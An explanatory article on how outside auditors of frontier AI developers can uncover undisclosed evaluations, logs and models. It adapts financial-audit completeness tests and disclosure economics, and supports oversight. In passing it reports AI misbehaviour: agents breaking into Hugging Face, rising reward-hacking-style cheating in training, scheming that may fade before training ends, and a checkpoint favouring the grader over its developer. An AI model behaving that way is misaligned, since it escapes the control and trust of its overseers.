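# How AI auditors can find evidence that a developer has not disclosed

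## Asking for evidence without knowing what exists

An AI audit is an examination of an AI developer, or one of its systems, by someone outside the company. The most ambitious kind covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as outsiders using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a US non-profit that launched in January 2026.

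An AI audit involves a developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and an auditor, which may be a non-profit like METR, a specialist organisation like Apollo Research or a government body like the UK AI Security Institute. Some of these organisations prefer to call themselves evaluators or assessors, but they all do an auditor's job of assessing a developer's safety or security from outside. Most of this work is still voluntary, but an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit.

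Even a good auditor starts without the company's knowledge of what evidence exists. An auditor can ask for the results of a sabotage test from March only if it knows that somebody ran the test. Asking for everything doesn't solve the problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents is as helpless as one given none.

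### What a developer holds

A developer's holdings are everything relevant that it has, including what its staff know but haven't recorded, whether or not the auditor has heard of it. The most obvious holdings are evaluation results, which include scores on tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour and the prompts, scoring rules and transcripts behind those scores. Holdings also include the models themselves, with the checkpoints (intermediate versions) saved during training and any variants kept for internal research or for a single customer. Logs record what happened in training and how people later used the model, and computing records show which jobs ran on which machines and for how long. Other documents include incident reports, memos that explain why management approved a release, and many internal messages, which may contain what the memos left out. Staff may also know things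 they never wrote down, for instance that a certain test always gave strange results and that the team stopped running it.

A single training run can generate more evidence than an outsider would think to ask for. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposed that third parties assess the training run as well as the finished model. By MINT Research's account, the proposal covers training data, reward signals and rollouts (the model's attempts at its training tasks). It also covers every branch point, every dataset that engineers added partway through and every training environment they swapped, along with a record of what they had seen and how they responded. An auditor who had only the released model would have no reason to suspect that an environment had been swapped.

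### Accuracy and completeness

A developer's disclosure is accurate if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. An auditor can check accuracy by picking a disclosed record and comparing it with something else, for example by rerunning an evaluation to see whether the score is the same. To check completeness, the auditor has to start somewhere other than the disclosure, because omitted records don't appear in it.

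Logs solve part of this problem. A company can protect a log so that any later change or deletion is visible. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI systems, points out that an action nobody logged leaves no gap in the log, so showing that a log is intact doesn't show that it is complete. The paper proposes making every external action of the AI system pass through a control point that records the action before carrying it out. That could work for software, but it wouldn't capture a decision that two managers make in conversation.

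An auditor can reach a false conclusion from accurate records if they are incomplete. Suppose a developer runs 400 safety evaluations on a model and gives the auditor full records of 382. It withholds the 18 with the worst results, the only ones in which the model crossed the company's own danger threshold. The auditor reads all 382 records, reruns some of the tests and finds no errors, because the records are accurate. It then reports that the model never crossed the threshold. In fact, the model crossed it in 18 of 400 evaluations, or 4.5 per cent, and for a dangerous ability a single crossing may be enough to stop a release.

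Checking more of the 382 records would not have helped the auditor, because none of the 18 were among them. With a bare list of all 400 and the right to draw 50 at random, the auditor would have had about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 18.

### Five reasons why an item may be missing

From outside, the auditor sees 382 records whatever the cause of the omission, but a remedy for one cause may be useless against another.

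Perhaps nobody ever created the item. The developer in the invented case may have skipped a 401st evaluation that would have been more useful than the other 400. In a real case, Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview described how the company screens training environments for problems. This process had failed to catch some bad environments before the model trained on them, and Anthropic wrote, as MINT Research reports, that it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of the process. A search, subpoena or whistleblower cannot produce a measurement that nobody took, so someone has to take it. Anthropic admitted the gap, but an auditor cannot count on a developer to do so.

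Other items once existed but have been lost or deleted. A team may clear out old logs to save storage, or a messaging system may delete its chats every 90 days. Evidence can also disappear during AI training. Apollo expects that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, may peak partway through training and disappear before the end. If the company kept no checkpoint from the middle, an auditor can do little except look for traces elsewhere. The useful remedy is a rule, set in advance, that requires the developer to keep such material for a fixed period.

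A company may also have evidence in its own files that it cannot find. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched its models' past written reasoning with an automated monitor, which it improved using what it learned from the investigation. According to MINT Research, the search found rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that had contributed to the model responsible for the break-in. An auditor who had asked for evidence of cheating a few months earlier might have received an honest answer but much less evidence. Penalties do little in such cases because the company is not refusing to hand anything over. Better search tools, time, and help from people who know the archive are more useful.

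Evidence can also be lost, less noticeably, when someone judges it irrelevant to the auditor's question, and the person deciding usually works for the developer. In the invented case, an engineer may have tagged the 18 evaluations "misconfigured" and thought no more about them. Apollo sees a similar bias in training, where developers investigate odd behaviour mainly to fix problems with capability and usability. They therefore have the least reason to examine the cases that most need an outsider. The auditor needs a say in what counts as relevant, which requires at least seeing descriptions of the material the developer would have put aside.

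The developer may also withhold the item on purpose, sometimes openly. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises under an agreed scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Readers of their report at least know where the investigation stopped. Secret withholding is much harder to deal with, because the person who answers the auditor's request may be the person hiding the item. Something other than the request has to lead to disclosure, such as a legal penalty for concealment or an employee who can speak safely. An independent record can also expose the omission, for example if the developer discloses 382 runs but its computing bill shows 400.

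An auditor seldom knows at the start which of these reasons applies. If it treats a filing problem as a cover-up, it antagonises the staff whose help it needs. Treating a cover-up as a filing problem is probably worse, since it gives whoever is responsible time to remove evidence.

### When a whole system is missing

Brundage and 47 co-authors described a larger version of the problem, which they call "portfolio blindness", in the frontier AI auditing framework that accompanied AVERI's launch. It occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. Developers rarely run a single model. They have preview builds for partners, fine-tuned versions for particular customers, research models that never leave the company, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the flagship may be true and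 still mislead anyone who applies it to the whole company. The developer in the invented case could hand over all 400 evaluations without the auditor learning of a second model that nobody had mentioned.

Even versions of one model can differ a good deal. Apollo fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on synthetic documents and then tested them. The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. MINT Research reports that, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier one. This is only one scenario in one run, but an auditor who had only the earlier checkpoint would have found the behaviour much less common.

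### The AI Assurance Levels

The AVERI framework also grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). Higher levels involve more access, time and cost. The levels are relevant to completeness because of what an audit at each one would still fail to detect.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the audit would still miss | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
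|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems; most deliberate deception | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Very difficult at least |
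| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Wholly novel evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Infeasible |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests a particular system through an interface, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key people. For much of the rest, it relies on written representations, which are statements of fact signed by management. The auditor does not see a system that management leaves out of these statements.

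AAL-2 replaces much of that trust with direct evidence. The auditor samples training and testing logs, interviews staff across several departments and reruns some of the company's own evaluations. The auditor still assumes that the areas it sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. The framework lists cherry-picking of evaluation results among the things an AAL-2 audit can catch, which seems optimistic for the invented case, because rerunning any of the 382 evaluations would only confirm its reported result. The auditor would discover the omission if it ran tests of its own that overlapped with the 18, or if it noticed that the company's records of computing use, which AAL-2 provides, showed more runs than the company had reported.

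At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default, and the auditor may look into any area of concern. Compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company used with the work it declared, should expose an undisclosed major training run. It might well miss 18 evaluations, which need far less computing power, although an auditor with this much access could look for them. Assurance at this level still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and aims for "treaty-grade" verification, which might support an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors at this level assume that the developer will take every opportunity to cheat. The framework credits AAL-3 with catching most concealment, but it explicitly lists selective disclosure as detectable only at AAL-4, which it describes as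 infeasible.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The audits they expect soon therefore largely presume that developers are acting in good faith. They call their cost figures very uncertain, and expect automation to lower costs over time unless rising stakes push spending up.

The cost estimates and feasibility judgements don't seem to have changed since. Two versions of the framework are in circulation. They differ on whether AAL-4 could detect a compromised hardware supply chain, but both give the same cost figures and describe AAL-4 as infeasible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) still cites the same four levels, from limited to very high assurance, and describes the framework's audit scope as the most expansive in the literature. Brundage wrote at the launch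 that the framework offers only a vision and that real auditing standards need far more detail. He regards AEF-1, the first standard from an association of evaluators that AVERI helped to found, as an early "bronze standard".

In August 2026 AVERI reported a pilot in which it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. According to MINT Research, the pilot dealt with a real obstacle to access, though the parties could not inspect all of the code. But it covered one small model that both sides had already agreed to test, and the method gives an auditor no way to learn what other models or results Google holds.

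Auditors and policymakers have several ways to get evidence they don't know to ask for. Curated disclosure is easy, but the developer under examination chooses what to hand over. An index lists what exists and describes each item well enough for the auditor to request it, without including the contents. A discovery right is an enforceable power to demand evidence that the holder has not offered. Interviews and protected reports from staff can reveal what nobody wrote down or what somebody would prefer to keep quiet. Inspectors and embedded evaluators examine the company from inside. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes embedded evaluators as having employee-like access to systems, staff and documentation, and chief executives of frontier developers have committed to hosting them.

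## Testing whether a record is complete

Financial auditors were looking for missing records long before anyone audited an AI developer. A company that wants to look healthier than it is can invent a sale, which puts a false entry in the accounts, or omit a debt, which gives auditors no entry to examine. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, treats these as separate problems. Under *AS 1105*, its current standard on audit evidence, managers who publish accounts claim both that the recorded items exist and that nothing is missing.

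### Vouching and tracing

Auditors check that entries are real by vouching. They start from the ledger, the company's own list of transactions, pick some entries, and ask for the invoice, contract or delivery note behind each one. If the ledger shows a purchase of laptops but no supplier sent an invoice, the purchase may be fictitious.

Vouching can't reveal a missing entry, because every item the auditor picks is already in the ledger. To find a missing entry, the auditor has to start from invoices and delivery notes and look for each one in the ledger. This is called tracing, and auditors don't always do it well. *Audit Monitoring Review*, a bulletin from the professional accountancy body ACCA, describes completeness testing as a common problem that its earlier issues had already raised.

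Many countries outside the United States use the International Standards on Auditing or national versions of them. The Australian version, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence*, uses accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers, to show how testing for exaggerated debts differs from testing for missing ones. An auditor who suspects that the company has exaggerated its debts can test the ones on its books. Those entries are irrelevant if the auditor suspects that debts are missing, so the auditor should look instead at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery records not matched to an invoice.

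In *Concealed Liabilities and Expenses*, a fraud scenario set in a US Defense Department agency, auditors try to trace sampled amounts to the payables ledger and notice that some invoices aren't there. They don't know why, so they ask management who enters invoices and what procedure those people are supposed to follow.

### The search for unrecorded liabilities

McGraw Hill's *Accrued Real Estate Taxes Account*, an extract from an auditing textbook, describes the search for unrecorded liabilities as a major test of completeness. The search relies on the fact that it is easier for a company to leave a debt out of its accounts than to avoid paying it.

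Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. In late February, the auditor picks a payment that left the company's bank account after that date, such as $40,000 to a consulting firm on 20 January, and checks the invoice to see when the consultants did the work. If they did it in January, the debt belongs to the new year and shouldn't appear in the old accounts. If they did it in November, the company already owed the money on 31 December, so the auditor looks for the $40,000 among the debts in the year-end accounts. If it isn't there, the accounts understate what the company owed.

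The bank payment is an independent record because the company made it to settle a bill, not to inform an auditor. The search still misses a debt that the company pays only after the auditor has left, or from an undisclosed account, so auditors also look at unpaid invoices and may write to suppliers directly.

Auditors can also get the search wrong. Fieldguide's *Search for Unrecorded Liabilities with AI*, an article from an audit software company, mentions a PCAOB enforcement case in which a team planned the search but never performed it. According to Fieldguide, a more common mistake is testing the wrong set of records. An auditor who picked items from the year-end list of debts, for instance, would be checking only entries that the company had already disclosed.

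### From computing jobs to evaluations

An AI auditor can use the same method if it finds a record that serves the same purpose as the bank payments. The most promising is probably the log of the job scheduler, the program that decides which computing jobs run on which machines. Engineers need this log to manage their chips, whether or not there is an audit. Computing bills, records of staff time and payments to outside testers may also help.

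The auditor draws a job from the log and checks which model it loaded, what test questions it used and where it saved the results. If the job was an evaluation, the auditor looks for it among the evaluations the developer disclosed. Starting from a disclosed evaluation and finding its job would only confirm that the evaluation took place.

In the invented case from the previous section, the developer ran 400 evaluations and disclosed 382. Suppose the scheduler log lists all 400 and the auditor draws 30 of them at random, without drawing any job twice. The chance that the first job is one of the disclosed evaluations is 382/400. If it is, 381 of the remaining 399 jobs are disclosed ones, so the chance for the second is 381/399. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives the chance that the auditor misses every omission:

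(382/400) × (381/399) × … × (353/371) ≈ 0.24

The chance of catching at least one of the 18 is therefore 1 − 0.24, or about 76 per cent. For a sample of 60, the last fraction in the multiplication is 323/341 and the product is about 0.05, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. These chances are much lower if the developer has withheld fewer evaluations.

| Jobs sampled out of 400 | Chance of a catch if 18 are missing | If 3 are missing | If 1 is missing |
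|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 76% | 21% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 95% | 39% | 15% |
| 120 | 99.9% | 66% | 30% |

For a 95 per cent chance of catching a single omission, the auditor would have to check 380 of the 400 jobs.

Sampling is useful mainly when each check takes a person's time. Both the PCAOB and the AUASB accept that an auditor may examine every item when software can do the work. If each disclosed evaluation carries its job number, a short program can compare the 400 jobs with the 382 disclosures and list the 18 jobs with no matching disclosure. Some of these may be crashed jobs or duplicates, but the auditor knows which ones to ask about.

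### When the developer has edited the log

These calculations assume that the log is complete. Suppose the developer deletes 18 rows before exporting the log for the auditor. The remaining 382 jobs match the 382 evaluations, so the auditor finds nothing wrong, however many jobs it checks. The AUASB similarly says that a test of payments is less reliable if the auditor picks them from an incomplete list.

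For this reason, the PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or the company's controls over it. An AI auditor could start by running the export itself, since evidence an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. It could also look for gaps in the job numbers. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, suggests sorting items by serial number in stock counts, which may show that some are missing. Similarly, if a scheduler numbers its jobs in order and the log jumps from 5,116 to 5,118, the auditor can ask about job 5,117. A developer could defeat this check by renumbering the rows after deleting some, but it would then have to alter every other record that used the old numbers.

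A better check uses a record that the developer doesn't control. Under US and international auditing standards, evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source is generally more reliable than a company's own records. Many developers rent computing power from cloud providers, and the providers' bills show how much each developer used. But a bill that the auditor gets through the developer could be missing pages. The PCAOB added a paragraph to AS 1105 that covers electronic information a company received from an outside source and then gave to its auditor. The auditor must find out how the company obtained and handled the information, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

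The auditor can avoid the problem by asking the cloud provider to reply directly to the auditor, as financial auditors do with banks and customers. But the provider may not be very independent, because some of the largest cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in the developers that rent from them. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so for much of its work there is no outside bill to request.

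The international rules in this area may become stricter. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the ISAs, proposed revisions to three of them, including the one on evidence. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate whether information is reliable, where they now need only consider it, and support their judgement by testing controls or in some other way. The IAASB would also drop wording about accepting records and documents as genuine. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for the final text, and the new rules would apply about 18 months later.

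### Compute accounting

Compute accounting extends this check from one log to all of a developer's computing power. The auditor first establishes how many chips the developer owns or rents and how long each was available. The auditor then adds up the computing time of every job the developer has declared, allows for idle and broken machines, and compares the totals. A large amount of unexplained computing time suggests that the declaration is incomplete.

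A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) available over 30 days. An undeclared training run that used 10,000 chips for 20 days would take up 4.8 million chip-hours, or nearly 7 per cent of the total, and would be hard to pass off as idle time. Evaluations are much smaller. If each of the 18 withheld runs used 500 chip-hours, they would total 9,000, or about 0.01 per cent. An error of 1 per cent of the total in the auditor's estimate of idle time would be 80 times as large as all 18 runs combined.

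To find a secret evaluation, the auditor needs a reliable list of individual jobs, because comparing total chip-hours can't reveal one. Comparing totals also can't show what a declared job did, because a developer could declare a training run as routine research and still account for every chip-hour.

Auditors need no new technology to match a single set of evaluations to a scheduler log, but access is still the main obstacle. Accounting for a whole company's computing power is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the allocation of computing power in the non-public information that auditors should see. It also recommends that philanthropists, governments and developers fund research to make the two highest assurance levels feasible, and that the leading developers take part in early trials.

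### Mislabelled jobs and work that leaves no trace

Even if a log accurately records every job, an auditor can fail to recognise an evaluation in it. An engineer may have named the job "debug-7", either to hide it or because they reused a name from the week before. If the auditor samples only jobs labelled as evaluations, it will miss this one.

The auditor could instead sample from all jobs, but a busy cluster runs a great many. If the 18 withheld evaluations are among 100,000 jobs, a sample of 60 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor would need to check around 15,300 jobs to raise this chance to 95 per cent.

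A more practical approach is to narrow the list using something other than the label. If only 2,000 of the jobs loaded the model under examination, a sample of 60 from those has about a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of the 18, and software could search all 2,000 for known test questions. This fails if someone ran the tests on a renamed copy of the model, so it makes sense to also draw a few jobs from the rest of the log. An auditor who finds a job called "debug-7" shouldn't simply accept an engineer's account of it. The PCAOB doesn't regard answers from a company's staff as sufficient evidence on their own, and the job's saved output should show what it was.

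Some relevant work never appears in the scheduler log as a separate job. For example, outside testers may spend a week trying to get dangerous advice from a model through an ordinary chat window, and their conversations will be mixed in with those of other users. To find such tests, the auditor can use financial auditors' search for unrecorded liabilities almost unchanged. It finds out what each of the developer's payments to testing firms was for, then looks for the resulting report in the disclosure. A payment in March may lead the auditor to a test in January that the developer never mentioned.

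Records of staff time can also provide leads. If three engineers spent most of March on sabotage tests and the developer has disclosed no sabotage test from March, the auditor can ask about that work. These records are likely to be patchy, since many technology companies don't ask salaried engineers to log their hours by task. Calendars show that people met but not what they decided. If two managers agree in a corridor to drop a worrying test, there may be no payment, job or calendar entry to trace.

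The auditor also has to act before the records are deleted. The AUASB notes that companies may keep electronic information for only a limited time, so auditors may have to do their work earlier or ask the company to keep the information longer. An AI auditor who waits for the final report on a model may find that the developer has already deleted the scheduler log from the start of training.

### Predictable tests

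Even a good test becomes much weaker when the company knows exactly how the auditor will carry it out. In March 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused HealthSouth, a large American operator of rehabilitation hospitals, of overstating its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. The alleged fraud included adding nonexistent assets to the books. According to the commission's complaint, accounting staff knew that the auditors questioned new assets at a facility only above a certain dollar amount, so they kept the false additions below it.

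Suppose an auditor checks only the entries above $5,000. Staff who want to add $1 million in false assets can make 250 entries of $4,000 each, and the auditor will see none of them. If the auditor instead draws 100 entries at random from a ledger of 10,000, it has about a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one false entry, although it still has to recognise that the entry is false.

US and Australian standards allow auditors to check only the items over a certain amount, since this can cover most of the money in an account with little work. But the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to extend the results to the unchecked items, and the AUASB says the check provides no evidence about them. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* also lists some unpredictability in the choice of procedures as a requirement. For example, auditors can count stock on an unexpected date or at a warehouse they haven't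 visited before.

A fixed threshold would help a developer that left out real entries, as in the invented case, just as it would help staff who added false ones, as HealthSouth's allegedly did. An AI auditor that examined only jobs above 1,000 chip-hours would miss all 18 withheld evaluations if each used 500. A developer that knew the threshold could also split a larger evaluation into jobs below it. The auditor should therefore obtain the whole log before revealing which jobs it will examine, choose some jobs at random, and change its other criteria from one audit to the next.

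Surprise doesn't help much when several people are lying. The PCAOB acknowledges that people who commit fraud may withhold evidence, and that several employees may give the auditor the same misleading explanation. Even a properly conducted audit may therefore miss a fraud, and a procedure that is good at finding mistakes may not detect deception. The PCAOB also notes that a missing document may have been lost or misfiled. Auditors should not assume that management is either honest or dishonest.

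A new international standard on fraud similarly bars auditors from designing their procedures to favour either evidence that supports management or evidence that contradicts it (IAASB, *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025). They must also reconsider their original assessment of the fraud risks before finishing the audit. For an AI auditor, this would mean putting as much effort into finding a nineteenth missing evaluation as into confirming the developer's explanation of the first 18.

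### Signed statements and restricted access

Even after tracing what they can, financial auditors require management to state in writing that it has handed everything over. PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment*, in which "AI" stands for auditing interpretation, summarises the main US requirements for these written representations. Managers must confirm that they have made all financial records and related data available, including those for amounts they consider too small to matter. An older list in the PCAOB's archive also includes statements that the minutes of board meetings are complete and that there are no unrecorded transactions.

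An AI developer could sign a similar statement, for instance that it has given the auditor a list of every evaluation of a model, including those that crashed or that staff considered irrelevant. The signature would not help the auditor find the 18 missing runs, but a manager who has to sign may check with the engineers first, and would find it harder to claim later that nobody had asked about the runs. The AUASB counts a refusal to sign as audit evidence. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment*, an auditor who meets a refusal cannot give an unqualified opinion (one without reservations), and ordinarily gives no opinion or withdraws from the audit.

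Similar rules apply when a company restricts what the auditor can examine, which auditors call a scope limitation. If the auditor can't do all the work it considers necessary but still wants to report, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires either a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a particular matter, or a disclaimer, which states that the auditor has no opinion. The choice depends on how much the missing evidence could matter, but a US auditor should ordinarily disclaim if the client imposed a significant restriction. The international standard, the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, requires a disclaimer if the auditor can't get enough evidence and any errors it missed could be both material and pervasive.

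When an auditor qualifies an opinion because evidence was missing, the PCAOB requires the exception to cover any effect that evidence might have had on the accounts, rather than the limit on the auditor's work. An AI auditor that knew about the 18 evaluations but could not see them would therefore write that it had found no crossing of the danger threshold, except for any crossings those 18 might have shown. In this case a disclaimer may be more honest, since a single crossing could reverse the conclusion.

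Deleted evidence can affect an audit report in the same way as withheld evidence. The PCAOB considers a qualification or disclaimer appropriate when evidence about an uncertain future event once existed but the auditor couldn't get it because of the company's policy on keeping records. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that deleted its scheduler logs after 90 days would not be entitled to a clean report on the period they covered.

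An audit can be narrow in scope without the auditor's access being restricted. US auditors may give an opinion on a company's balance sheet alone if they have full access to the information behind it. An AI auditor could likewise give an unqualified opinion on one model if it had full access to the records about that model and its report made clear that it covered no others. But no equivalent rule prohibits an AI auditor from giving an unqualified opinion after a developer has refused it the logs, because the field has no body like the PCAOB to make one. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating such a body, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

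## What silence tells an auditor

Sometimes an auditor has only a disclosure that doesn't mention something, such as a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. It has no log to trace from, and nobody has refused it anything. Since around 1980, economists have studied what a reader can conclude from this kind of gap. Their models deal with evidence that its holder can hide but not forge, such as an exam certificate that a job applicant can leave out of an application. An auditor is in roughly the employer's position if it can check the accuracy of a disclosure but not its completeness.

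### Why a developer might disclose bad results

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes that each hold up to 100. The seller can label a box with the exact number, write "at least" some number, or write nothing, but cannot lie. Grossman argued that buyers should assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples in the box would have earned more by writing "at least three". Buyers should also assume that a box labelled "at least six" contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so, and the seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

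The same reasoning applies to a developer with a test result between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), where every value is equally likely. If the auditor treats silence as an average result of 0.5, any developer with a better result will disclose it. Silence then comes only from developers with results below 0.5, which average 0.25, so the auditor lowers its estimate to 0.25. Developers with results above 0.25 then disclose too, and the estimate falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the auditor treats silence as a 0 and developers disclose every result above 0. A developer with a result of 0 gains nothing by hiding it.

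It depends on several premises:

- The developer cannot lie. If a disclosed 0.8 might really be a 0.2, a good result would prove nothing.
- Disclosing a result and checking it cost nothing. Otherwise a developer might stay silent to save money or protect a secret.
- The auditor knows that the developer has the result. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.
- Both sides agree on which results are better, and the developer wants the auditor to think as well of the model as possible.
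- The auditor draws the sceptical conclusion, and the developer expects it to.

The list doesn't include goodwill, because Grossman assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again. He made that assumption to give the seller the strongest reason to hide bad news.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Milgrom pointed out that the argument assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An auditor who could verify that would have no completeness problem. Milgrom suggested that others study the case where the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has.

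Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the auditor in the invented case had time to read only 50 of the 400 evaluations and let the developer choose them, it would see the 50 most favourable and could conclude only that the other 350 were no better than the worst of those.

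### When the result may not exist

Managers often keep quiet about information that would not harm their business if it came out. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain this with a model in which investors don't know whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. A manager with no news cannot prove it, so one with bad news can pass for uninformed. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the model further.

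Let p be the probability that an AI developer has a result, and let results again be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer discloses a result if it is better than what the auditor would assume from silence, so it withholds results below some threshold, t.

The auditor can meet silence for two reasons. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and the auditor's best guess about the model is the average, 1/2. With probability p × t there is a result below the threshold, and these results average t/2. Weighting the two guesses by their probabilities gives the auditor's estimate after silence:

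[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out gives:

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The table shows the threshold for three values of p. The last column gives the chance that a silent developer's model is among the worst tenth of all models, assuming that every model has an underlying score, whether or not anyone has measured it.

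| Chance that a result exists (p) | Developer withholds results below (t) | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a result | Chance that a silent developer's model is in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 91% |

At p = 0.5, silence is weak evidence. It raises the chance that the model is in the worst tenth only from 10 to 14 per cent, and most silent developers are hiding nothing. Silence becomes strong evidence that the developer is hiding a bad result when p = 0.99. But even then the developer withholds the worst 9 per cent of results, which are the ones a safety auditor most needs.

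Honest developers lose out under this arrangement. At p = 0.5, the auditor assigns every silent developer a score of 0.41. That is higher than the 0.21 average of developers hiding a result, but lower than the 0.5 average of honest developers that never ran the test, who have no way to show that they deserve a higher score.

A developer with a good reputation can also withhold better results. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, Jiang (2025) explains that investors who expect better results give a silent firm more benefit of the doubt, which raises the threshold. For example, if everyone knows that one developer's results lie between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, its threshold at p = 0.5 is 1.41. It will withhold a 1.3, which would be an excellent result for anyone else. But it doesn't withhold a larger share of its results. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets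 Lecture 8*, Smith shows that when results follow a bell curve, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the average or the spread.

Dye's model has only one possible result, but later models allow many. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of this work is that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the holder cannot prove that there is no more.

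### The value of proving that a test took place

If an auditor can prove that the developer ran a particular test, p becomes 1 for that test and the threshold falls to 0. The auditor can then treat silence as the worst result, so the developer does better to disclose any result that is not the worst. This makes the proof useful even if the auditor cannot see the result. A line in the job scheduler's log or an entry in a register of tests could be enough.

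Even a chance that the auditor will get this proof lowers the threshold. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. To include this effect in the calculation above, suppose p is 0.5 and the auditor has some chance of learning whether a result exists. If it learns that the developer is hiding one, it estimates the result at t/2, the average of the withheld results. The threshold then falls from 0.41 to 0.28 if the chance of learning is 50 per cent, and to 0.08 if it is 90 per cent.

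Good logs would also help honest developers. A complete log with no sign of a test is evidence that the developer has no result to hide, so the auditor would have no reason to mark it down for its silence.

The proof has to be specific. If the auditor knows only that the developer ran some biology test, the developer can disclose an easy one. The number of runs matters too. Suppose a developer runs a noisy test five times, each run is equally likely to give any score from 0 to 1, and the developer reports only the best score. The reported score will average 0.83, although the average of all the runs is 0.5. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a sender who can run extra experiments in private and disclose only some of them. It defines a reader's "naive belief" as what the reader would believe if they thought the sender had disclosed every experiment. An auditor who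 assumes the reported score came from the only run has a naive belief, as does the auditor in the invented case who reads 382 evaluations and assumes there were no others.

### When disclosure has a cost

A developer can also stay silent when everyone knows that it has a result. In a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, which both Jiang and Smith teach, disclosure has a fixed cost, such as the loss of a trade secret. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cost is c, a developer whose result is at the disclosure threshold t gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when t = 2c, so at a cost of 0.1 the developer withholds every result below 0.2.

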